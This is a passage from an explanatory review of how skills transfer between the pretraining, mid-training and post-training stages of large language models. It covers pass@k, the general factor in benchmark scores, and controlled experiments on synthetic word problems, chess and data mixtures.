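# Transfer of knowledge and skills across the training stages of large language models, and the comparison with human general intelligence

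## Training stages, transfer and general ability: the terms of the question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Developers train it in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, uses a broad body of text. Mid-training is shorter and uses selected material, much of it mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Post-training covers everything after that and trains the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. Each stage starts from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that the previous stage produced. A finished model's ability to solve an equation may therefore come from any of the stages, or may have required two of them together.

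Transfer is a change, for better or worse, in performance on tasks that a piece of training did not include. Its size matters because developers have to pay to train each skill separately if, for example, training on mathematics doesn't also improve legal reasoning. The evidence from finished models is mixed. They do expert work on some tasks but fail on others that most people find easy, an unevenness often called jaggedness, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has remarked that they generalise worse than people. Psychologists have studied a related question for over a century, which is why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on the rest. Some researchers now apply the psychologists' statistical methods to models.

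### One word problem through the stages

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sells in total. She sells 24 in May, which is half of 48, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72.

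Suppose the pretraining text includes a web page with this problem and its solution. At every position on the page, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1 and about 0.1 if it was 0.9. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Being able to divide helps the model predict "24" after "48/2 =". A few tokens later, a sense of the topic is enough to predict "clips". The model learns arithmetic, spelling, facts and tone from the same kind of loss, which doesn't single out the division as the point of the page.

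Mid-training usually keeps this objective but changes the text (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*). The new text can include large numbers of problems like Natalia's. For the open model Olmo 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) took the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K, and generated 100 similar problems for each, with solutions in Python and discussions in conversational English. A short trial run on an equal mix of this material and web text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9, even though the new problems were modeled only on MATH.

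In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a question and learns to imitate a given answer. Cobbe and colleagues used the same next-token loss as in pretraining and changed only the form of the text, which was always a question followed by a good solution. Because this loss measures resemblance to the demonstration, even a correct solution incurs a loss if it is worded differently. The form of the demonstrations also matters a lot. Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of test problems when fine-tuned on full solutions, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the final answer directly.

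Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the demonstration. The model writes its own solution, a program extracts the final number, and the program checks whether it is 72. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, states the quantity to maximise as

reward = v − β · KL

where v is 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the model at the start of this training, and β sets the price of drifting. Training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. Wording no longer matters, and neither does sound reasoning, since a muddled solution that happens to end in 72 earns the full 10. The method also has a plain precondition. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce.

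The stages differ greatly in size. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining for its largest model and about 1.9 trillion of mid-training. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion. The order of the later stages also varies between projects. Ettinger and colleagues went from SFT to preference tuning (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and then to RLVR. The K2 team ran reinforcement learning first, in five separate domains, then merged the five resulting models by combining their weights, and finished with SFT.

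The names of training stages also vary in meaning. The word "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025). The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) counts mid-training as part of post-training, and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a mid-training stage that includes reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon's pretraining corpus already contains mathematical solutions and text in the style of SFT data. A finding about the effect of mid-training at one laboratory may therefore concern something that another laboratory does earlier or later. The term "base model" varies too, because it means the model as it stands before the training step under study. In a study of reinforcement learning, that could be a model fresh from pretraining or one that has already been through SFT.

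### Forward, sideways and backward transfer

A model needs some reading ability and some arithmetic before it can learn from Natalia's problem through RLVR. This dependence of later learning on earlier training is forward transfer. Sideways transfer is a gain or loss in one domain caused by training in another, such as when training on word problems makes a model better or worse at coding. Backward transfer is the effect of later training on what the model had already learned, and it is usually called catastrophic forgetting when it is large and negative.

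The formal definitions of backward and forward transfer come from work on networks that learn a sequence of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the network on every task after each round of training. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and let T be the last task. Backward transfer is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over the tasks before T, which is the change in accuracy on a task from the end of its own training to the end of all training. Forward transfer is the average of R(i−1, i) − b(i), where R(i−1, i) is the accuracy on task i just before training on it and b(i) is the accuracy of an untrained network on the same task.

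That forward measure can't distinguish between two models that both score zero on a task beforehand, even if one then learns it in a tenth of the time the other needs. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) uses the wider sense of transfer, an improvement in learning a new task thanks to earlier ones, which matters most for training stages. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), for instance, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% at the same compute, on hard problems that needed more reasoning steps than those in the pretraining data.

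To measure sideways transfer, researchers compare a model's scores before and after training, using out-of-domain tests, which differ in kind from the training tasks. The Tülu 3 team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RLVR on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of checkable instructions. Its GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, stayed at 83.9, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 68.7 to 68.2. That is almost no sideways transfer, though the run was short and used roughly 30,000 prompts.

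An average score can be a misleading measure of backward transfer. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after a training step may have lost ten answers and gained ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the answers question by question. It counts a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer, then subtracts the changes expected by chance. Without this correction, a model that guessed at random on four-option questions both times would appear to forget about 19% of them. By this count, a model that answers more mathematics questions after mathematical training also shows "backward transfer", though most people would call that learning. Only the change on untrained material is transfer in the sense defined above.

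Facts, skills and behavioural tendencies may all transfer, but they differ in how widely they apply. Another GSM8K problem, about cookies, requires the fact that a dozen is twelve. Harmon and colleagues point out that one fact cannot substitute for another. For example, knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. A skill, such as halving a quantity and adding the result, works on numbers that never occurred in training. A tendency is a habit of response, such as writing out the steps or replying in code, and it can affect every task at once.

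A model's tendencies make transfer results hard to interpret. During the development of Olmo 3, a trial run included the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. Ettinger and colleagues traced the collapse mainly to the scoring program, which could not find the answers among the markers that the model now printed. From the drop alone, a reader might have concluded that the model could no longer do arithmetic. Similarly, a gain across many tests after mathematical training could mean that the model reasons better, or only that it has developed a habit of laying out the steps before the answer.

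### Pass@k

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, its pass@10 is about 18%, and its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. A model that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore be very likely to succeed at least once in a large batch. This is why pass@k comes up in arguments about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

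For a whole benchmark, the formula is applied to each problem separately, and the results are then averaged. The order matters. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. At k = 128, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%.

In practice, nobody knows p. Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimate of pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one. This equals 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, pass@10 comes to 19.1%. Using 2% as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 18.3%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average.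 The standard estimate assumes independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises work that treats the test cases of one program as separate attempts.

Pass@k can be misleading because guessing inflates it. On a four-option question, for example, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time. Pass@k can also move in the opposite direction from pass@1. When Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning a model on the same GSM8K problems, its success rate with one guess kept rising, while its success rate with 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply as its solutions became less varied.

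### Correlated scores and the general factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 0 means there is no such relation. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Arithmetic | History | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 65 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 75 |

Arithmetic and history scores correlate at 0.92, arithmetic and coding at 0.95, and history and coding at 0.77. These correlations are all positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. Charles Spearman reported the pattern in human test scores in 1904 and proposed a single general ability to explain it. The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that summarises most of what such scores have in common. In the table, g is close to each model's average score, and it captures about 92% of the variation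 once the tests are on a common scale. In people it typically captures 40 to 50%, and researchers still dispute the reasons.

Real models show the pattern too. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of this comes from the choice of models. A system from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation.

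If one underlying ability drove all the scores, improving it by training in one domain should raise performance in the others. In the table, each extra point in arithmetic goes with about 0.65 points in history and one point in coding. This suggests that a model that gained ten points in arithmetic through the common ability should gain six or seven in history.

The correlations alone cannot show that this would happen. Suppose that A to D are successive products of one company, which buys more arithmetic data, history data and code for every release. The table would then look the same even if the three skills were unrelated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent", and concludes that benchmark scores look much the same under both. Separating them requires an intervention, such as training model B on arithmetic alone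 and then testing it on history and code.

Even that experiment would be hard to interpret. If scores in history and coding stay flat, the model might still have a general ability that arithmetic drills do not improve, much as a person can practise one type of test question without becoming cleverer. If the scores rise, the cause could be something narrower than general ability, such as a shared sub-skill or the habit of writing out steps. To argue convincingly for a general ability, experimenters would need to know the model's earlier training data and find gains on tests that share neither content nor format with the new training.

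## Small models trained from scratch on synthetic problems

Companies rarely disclose what went into a model's pretraining, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a skill that appears later was new to it. To avoid this problem, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue of Carnegie Mellon University trained small models from scratch, entirely on word problems they generated by computer, for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025). They therefore knew exactly which kinds of problem a model had seen before each later stage.

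### From a graph to a word problem

Every problem begins as a dependency graph, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow runs from one quantity to another that depends on it. An invented example has four quantities:

- L = 4
- E = L + 3
- T = L + E
- B = 2 × T

A template then supplies the words. With a zoo template, the problem could read: "South Zoo has 4 lions. It has 3 more elephants than lions. North Zoo has twice as many bears as South Zoo has animals. How many bears does North Zoo have?" The model learns to write its solution as a series of definitions, here L = 4 for the lions, E = 4 + 3 = 7 for the elephants, T = 4 + 7 = 11 for all the animals in South Zoo, and B = 2 × 11 = 22 for the bears. The generator deliberately leaves some relations unstated, such as the total being lions plus elephants, and the model has to fill them in.

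A school template turns the same graph into a different story with the same arithmetic and answer. In this version, Westhaven has 4 elementary schools and 3 more high schools than elementary schools, and Brightford has twice as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools in total.

Difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations, which is three here. (The paper's formal definition counts arrows, which gives four because the total depends on two quantities.) A program marks a solution correct only if it defines every quantity in the graph, derives each one from the right other quantities, and gives each the right value. Extra steps do no harm, but a model that jumped from the elephants straight to "B = 22" would get no credit. These checks keep lucky guesses out of the pass@128 scores.

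The models have 100 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens, and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens. The pretraining text already consisted of questions with worked solutions, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained (base) model. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

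### Reinforcement learning at four levels of difficulty

In the first set of runs, pretraining contained problems of 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model could solve nearly all of these problems, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang, Neubig and Yue then applied reinforcement learning to this base model in four separate runs, each with about 200,000 problems from one range: 7–10 operations (8–10 according to their data table), 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20.

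On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the models trained on. Beyond that range, the choice of training problems made a large difference. Training on problems of 11–14 operations improved pass@128 on new problems of that length and on longer ones, and the largest gain reported for well-chosen problems was 42 points. The reward rose steadily during training on problems of 9–12 or 11–14 operations but stagnated on the easiest and hardest sets. Some stagnation is unavoidable with GRPO, because it learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, which disappear if all the attempts succeed or all fail.

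The authors find reinforcement learning productive on problems at the model's "edge of competence", meaning those it usually fails on one attempt but sometimes solves in many. They advise developers to train on such problems and to repeat the selection as the model improves, because it may now sometimes solve problems that were previously impossible for it.

The evidence for a productive zone is good, but loosely defined claims about "true capability gains" need more care. The lack of improvement within the pretraining range is partly a ceiling effect. If the base model already solves nearly everything in 128 attempts, no training method could raise its pass@128 by much. The gains on longer problems can also be explained by greater reliability on steps the model already knew. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves a 15-step problem about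 once in 2,000 attempts, and its pass@128 is about 6%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 80%, pass@128 rises to 99%, although the model has learned no new kind of step. Whether to call this a new ability or a more reliable old one is largely a matter of definition, and researchers have the same dispute about full-size models.

Pretraining also affects how much reinforcement learning can add. In another set of runs, Zhang, Neubig and Yue always used problems of 11–14 operations for reinforcement learning and varied the share of harder problems (8–10 operations) in pretraining. A larger share always led to a better final model, but reinforcement learning helped most when the share was 20%, raising pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points. With almost no such problems in pretraining, the reward hardly improved during reinforcement learning.

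Whether problems are too hard to train on depends on the rest of the training set. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) built on the same framework in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* and also tested a much larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about 3 billion parameters and was pretrained on real text. They used reinforcement learning to train it on systems of arithmetic equations, graded by how much reasoning each one needed. After training on level-15 problems alone, the model solved 52.9% of new level-15 problems. It solved 96.2% after training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on a mix of only levels 1 to 10. A small model pretrained on synthetic data solved 43% of level-20 problems after training on level 20 alone and 85% after training on all levels up to 20.

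Ran-Milo and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a one-layer network on a simpler task. The network is given two chains of arrows and a starting point, and it has to find the end of the chain containing that point. At first it follows the arrows only slightly more often than it goes against them, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. If it starts far from the end, it will almost certainly jump along the way and reach the right end about half the time, so following the arrows slightly more often barely increases its reward. If it starts close to the end, the same improvement increases the reward immediately, and once the network has learned to follow the arrows, it can repeat the step over any distance. Without easy examples, the network stays essentially unchanged for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, whereas with them the time needed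 grows roughly with the square of the length.

Training on only very simple problems also failed to prepare the model for hard ones. Training seems to work when the problems start within the model's reach and extend well beyond a single step.

### The same problems in a new setting

The result people most often take from the paper is about new settings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models mainly on problems about zoos, which took 2 to 20 operations. Problems about schools, all with just two operations, made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems of 2 to 20 operations, half about zoos and half about schools.

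At 0% and 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to make the models competent at school problems. At 1%, it succeeded even on school problems of 20 operations, ten times as long as any the models had seen in pretraining. Pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The authors conclude that reinforcement learning needs a "seed" in the base model and that 1% is enough.

This result shows what a model needs before it can learn school problems from rewards, which is forward transfer. It isn't evidence of transfer to an untrained setting, because half of the reinforcement learning problems were about schools. Two further experiments in the appendix test for such transfer by reducing the share of school problems in reinforcement learning, in one of them to as little as zero after the same 1% seed. The table shows the results together.

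| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Effect on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1%, two operations | 50% | Little or none |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | Success up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations | 0% or 1% | Little |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | Pass@128 up by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial gain |

The third row comes closest to testing sideways transfer from a seed of simple problems, and the transfer was poor. The model could carry out long calculations about zoos and had met simple problems about schools, but further practice with zoos did little for its long calculations about schools. It also needed some school problems during reinforcement learning. In the last row, pretraining included school problems of every length, and a share of 0.1% was enough for practice with zoos to help. Whether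 0.1% is enough therefore depends on what it contains and on what training follows, so the 1% figure is not a general rule.

The threshold is also approximate because the experiment included no shares between 0.1% and 1%, so it could be anywhere in that interval. Even 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, which is a large number of school problems (half a million if a two-operation problem takes 200 tokens). And because the total amount of pretraining stayed the same, the results can't show whether the share or the absolute number of problems matters.

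A larger problem is that the settings are so similar. Zoo and school problems use the same operations and solution layout, and differ only in their nouns and in which sums the text leaves unstated. Going from one to the other is a much smaller step than going from mathematics to law. On the other hand, a total absence of school problems is a harsher condition than a model trained on web text would face, since its training data would at least mention schools. The failure at 0% may therefore overstate how badly reinforcement learning would do in a field that is rare rather than absent.

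Zhang, Neubig and Yue also ask whether their models create new reasoning or copy old patterns. They compared the graphs of correct school solutions with the graphs of zoo problems and found less resemblance on harder problems, which they take as a sign of novelty. I don't think this shows much, because their marking scheme counts a solution as correct only if it reproduces the dependencies in the problem's own graph, so the problem largely determines the structure of any correct solution.

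One result about backward transfer is clearer. Performance on zoo problems remained stable even when all the reinforcement learning problems were about schools, so learning the new setting did not harm performance on the old one, at least when the two were this similar.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Mid-training in these experiments concentrates on harder problems with worked solutions. To compare it fairly with reinforcement learning, Zhang, Neubig and Yue convert the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

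T_RL ≈ (5/3) · N · r · L

N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each (6), and L is the maximum length of the problem and the attempt together (2,048 tokens). The factor 5/3 is the ratio of computation per token in reinforcement learning to that in ordinary training. For a model with P parameters, ordinary training takes about 6P arithmetic operations per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10P, made up of 2P to generate the token, 2P to run the reference model for the KL penalty, and 6P to update the weights.

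With a total budget T and a share β for reinforcement learning, mid-training receives (1 − β)T tokens and reinforcement learning receives the equivalent of βT. One reinforcement learning step on 1,024 problems is equivalent to about 21 million tokens of mid-training. The paper applies this conversion inconsistently. Its main text pairs 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but by its own formula those steps are equivalent to 2.1 billion tokens, and its appendix lists 50 steps for the 1-billion-token budget.

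The experiment compared mid-training alone, reinforcement learning alone, and mixtures with β at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both stages used mostly problems of 11–14 operations, plus some easier ones to prevent forgetting. On new problems of 11–14 operations, mid-training alone and the mixture with β = 0.2 did better than the options that were mostly reinforcement learning, and β = 0.2 had the best pass@1. On problems of 15–20 operations, which neither stage included, β = 0.8 had the best pass@1. Only this second test measures transfer to longer problems, and the 10.8% advantage over reinforcement learning alone was measured on it.

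That advantage doesn't hold at every budget. For pass@128 on the longest problems, β = 0.8 was best at 4.2 billion tokens, but reinforcement learning alone was best at 8.4 billion and above. These budgets are also unusually large relative to pretraining. A budget of 8.4 billion tokens is close to the 10 billion used for pretraining, whereas Olmo 3's mid-training used less than 2% as many tokens as its pretraining.

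A larger study of chess found a similar shift towards reinforcement learning as budgets grow. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. When they divided computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, small budgets were best used almost entirely for pretraining. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. The pretraining loss also predicted a model's pass@1 after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining improved faster. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion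 tokens of mathematical text, so the relation is less likely to be specific to chess.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) interprets the word-problem experiments as evidence that mid-training supplies missing basic skills and reinforcement learning combines them. The budget experiment only partly fits this description, because pretraining had already covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mid-training added longer chains of these operations, along with complete worked solutions that the model trained with reinforcement learning alone was not given. Some of the benefit may come from training on those solutions. The school problems are a better example of a missing basic skill, although the models' first exposure to it came in pretraining.

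### Rewarding the steps

Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried rewarding the final answer alone and also tried rewards that depend on the intermediate steps. The latter either mixed a score for the steps with a score for the answer or rewarded a correct answer only if every step was correct. They report that these step-dependent rewards raised pass@1 by 4–5% on problems of 15–20 operations and reduced structural errors.

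This claim is in some doubt. *Reproduction logbook*, an entry in the ICML 2026 Agent Reproducibility Challenge, checked the paper's figures and released data for consistency but trained no models, so it isn't a replication. It upheld five claims, including those about the edge of competence, the 1% seed and the fixed budget, but rejected the claim about rewards. In the released results for the hardest problems, the rate of shortcuts fell from 46% to 38% and 25% under two step-based rewards, but pass@128 also fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7% respectively. An audit of this kind deserves limited trust, but pass@1 can't exceed pass@128, so if the reported gain is in percentage points, the reported and released results can't describe the same models on the same test.

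The question also affects the other experiments. One checkpoint from the school experiments, published in Interplay-LM-Reasoning's *context_pretrain_2*, has "process_strict" in its name, which suggests that its training rewarded only fully correct working. If so, rewarding correct answers regardless of the working might give different results.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on several styles of solution at once. With only one style, it would be impossible to tell whether reinforcement learning changes how a model answers or how well it reasons. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters and learned from mathematical documents mixed with up to three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM writes each solution as a Python function, OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses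 ordinary prose, so the researchers could tell which dataset an answer's style came from. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, rewarding only the final answer.

A 150-million-parameter model that had learned all three styles switched almost entirely to Python functions within the first pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose most during that period. By the end, its most common answer across 64 attempts was correct about 5 percentage points more often than before, but its pass@64 had fallen slightly. A stronger KL penalty preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1. Much of the improvement therefore came from the model settling on one response style it had already learned.

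A model doesn't always converge on its most accurate answer style. One small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% as TinyGSM functions, and it converged on the functions, which were more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The starting shares were similar and the functions were still more accurate, but the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its final score was lower.

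Model size also changed the outcome. With the same three sets of solved problems, the 1-billion-parameter model moved towards prose, even though prose was its rarest style at the start and the Python functions were more accurate. It finished with a higher score than the small model. The word-problem experiments used only 100-million-parameter models, and if a preference can reverse between 150 million and 1 billion parameters, a threshold such as 1% could easily change with size too.

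Zhao and colleagues also tested for transfer to harder mathematics. They trained their 1-billion-parameter models on GSM8K questions with reinforcement learning, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Solved problems in pretraining | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
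| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three | 33.4% | 43.8% |

Every model improved on MATH-500, and those pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained about ten points. But OpenMathInstruct2 contains problems generated from MATH's training questions, so MATH-500 was fairly familiar from pretraining even though it was out-of-domain for reinforcement learning. The gain may be another case of reinforcement learning drawing out what a model learned in pretraining. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to classify the errors that the models no longer made. Most were misreadings of the question or faulty algebra and logic, so better arithmetic can't fully explain the gains. On recent problems from AIME, a much harder competition, pass@1 barely changed, but pass@64 improved.

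Pretraining data also affected how much a model gained from reinforcement learning. Small models that had made more passes through TinyGSM scored higher before reinforcement learning and gained more from it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues reached a compatible result by applying reinforcement learning to checkpoints from partway through pretraining of a language model that they trained from scratch. Reinforcement learning worked very early in pretraining, and on harder problems its success depended more on the pretraining data than on the size of the model.

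The chess models provide the most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already does. Shen and colleagues compared the probability of each move in the fine-tuned model with its probability after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes made very unlikely correct moves more likely, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For the larger models, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more effectively.

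## Changing the data that real models see before post-training

Nobody can list every skill in a trillion tokens of web text, so experiments on real text are less controlled than the word-problem studies. Researchers can still change one part of the training data, keep the later stages the same, and compare the finished models.

### Llama and Qwen

Researchers tried this partly because the same reinforcement learning recipe worked on some open models and failed on others. *OctoThinker* compared two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, after identical reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen improved substantially on easy and hard tests, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It typically wrote a boxed answer first, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

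The pretraining data of both families is largely undisclosed, so the researchers altered Llama. They gave separate copies 20 billion tokens of mid-training, each on a different data mixture, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. MegaMath-Web-Pro, a carefully cleaned collection of mathematical web pages, made reinforcement learning much more effective. FineMath-4plus, another such collection, helped only slightly, and the repetition returned. Devoting a tenth of the mixture to long worked solutions improved the results after reinforcement learning but made the training unstable. Changing the prompt template and raising the length limit in stages made it more stable.

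In a longer run, models with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token model did better afterwards. The extra 30 billion tokens had prepared the model for later learning in a way that didn't show up in the earlier benchmark scores.

The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then 20 billion tokens, 30% of which were questions with solutions. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 10.6 to between 23.5 and 27.3, depending on the kind of solutions. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B.

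This shows that more mathematical text can make Llama respond to reinforcement learning, but not that a lack of such text is why Llama originally responded differently from Qwen, because Qwen's data is unknown. Some of Llama's trouble also seems to have been with the format of its answers, given how much the prompt template mattered.

### Reasoning data from the start of pretraining

If worked solutions help in mid-training, they might help more in pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline saw a general corpus of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three models, reasoning data in question-and-answer form made up 20% of the mixture. This data came from a varied set of 336 billion tokens for one model, from 1.2 million curated examples with long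 solutions for another, and from both sets combined for the third. All four models then went through SFT on 4.8 million reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning.

Immediately after pretraining, the model with the large varied set led the baseline by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code, while the small curated set helped only modestly. The advantage of early reasoning data lasted through post-training and reached 19% on expert-level benchmarks. The baseline did not catch up even with heavier SFT. Adding the curated examples to the varied set made almost no difference at first but added another 4% after SFT. Llama's longer mid-training had a similar delayed benefit.

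The baseline's failure to catch up may reflect the amount of reasoning data as well as its timing. A fifth of the 1 trillion tokens, or 200 billion, was reasoning data. To match that in one pass, the 4.8 million SFT examples would have to average over 40,000 tokens each, which is more than the 32,000-token context length allows.

Akter and colleagues also conclude that variety matters most in pretraining and quality matters most in SFT. But 1.2 million examples can fill 200 billion tokens only if they average about 167,000 tokens each or are repeated many times. Repetition, rather than lack of variety, could explain why the curated set performed poorly in pretraining.

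Reasoning data also displaces other text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, studied this trade-off mainly in a one-layer network and an artificial world of 64 entities and 8 relations. The network saw every fact on its own but only some of them in chains of reasoning, and was tested on whether it could use the remaining facts in chains too. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. Perhaps surprisingly, longer chains called for a larger share of single facts. The researchers attribute this to long chains using up more of a fixed budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts more valuable.

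### Measuring the distance between datasets

*OctoThinker* found that the choice of corpus matters. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tried to predict which corpus helps with which task. They trained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters for 128 billion tokens on C4, a general web corpus. For the mid-trained versions, they replaced part of C4 with specialised data from some point in training onwards. They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets and measured the loss on unseen examples. The table gives the change in that loss for the 1-billion-parameter model, compared with pretraining on C4 alone. Negative numbers are improvements.

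| Specialised data in the mixture | Python code | GSM8K | General instructions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20% | −0.286 | −0.015 | −0.001 | +0.015 |
| Mathematics, 12% | 0.000 | −0.091 | −0.006 | +0.018 |
| Instructions, 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| High-quality web text, 20% | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.001 |

The improvement of 0.286 means that the probability the model gave the right token rose by about a third, as a geometric average. The gains were concentrated where the mid-training data matched the task. Code helped with GSM8K about a sixth as much as mathematics did, but mathematics didn't help with code. Sideways transfer was therefore weak, at least as measured by loss. The experiment didn't test how many problems the models could solve.

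To measure distance, Liu and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in two datasets and combined three measures of overlap:

proximity = 0.4 × cosine + 0.3 × Jaccard + 0.3 × JS similarity

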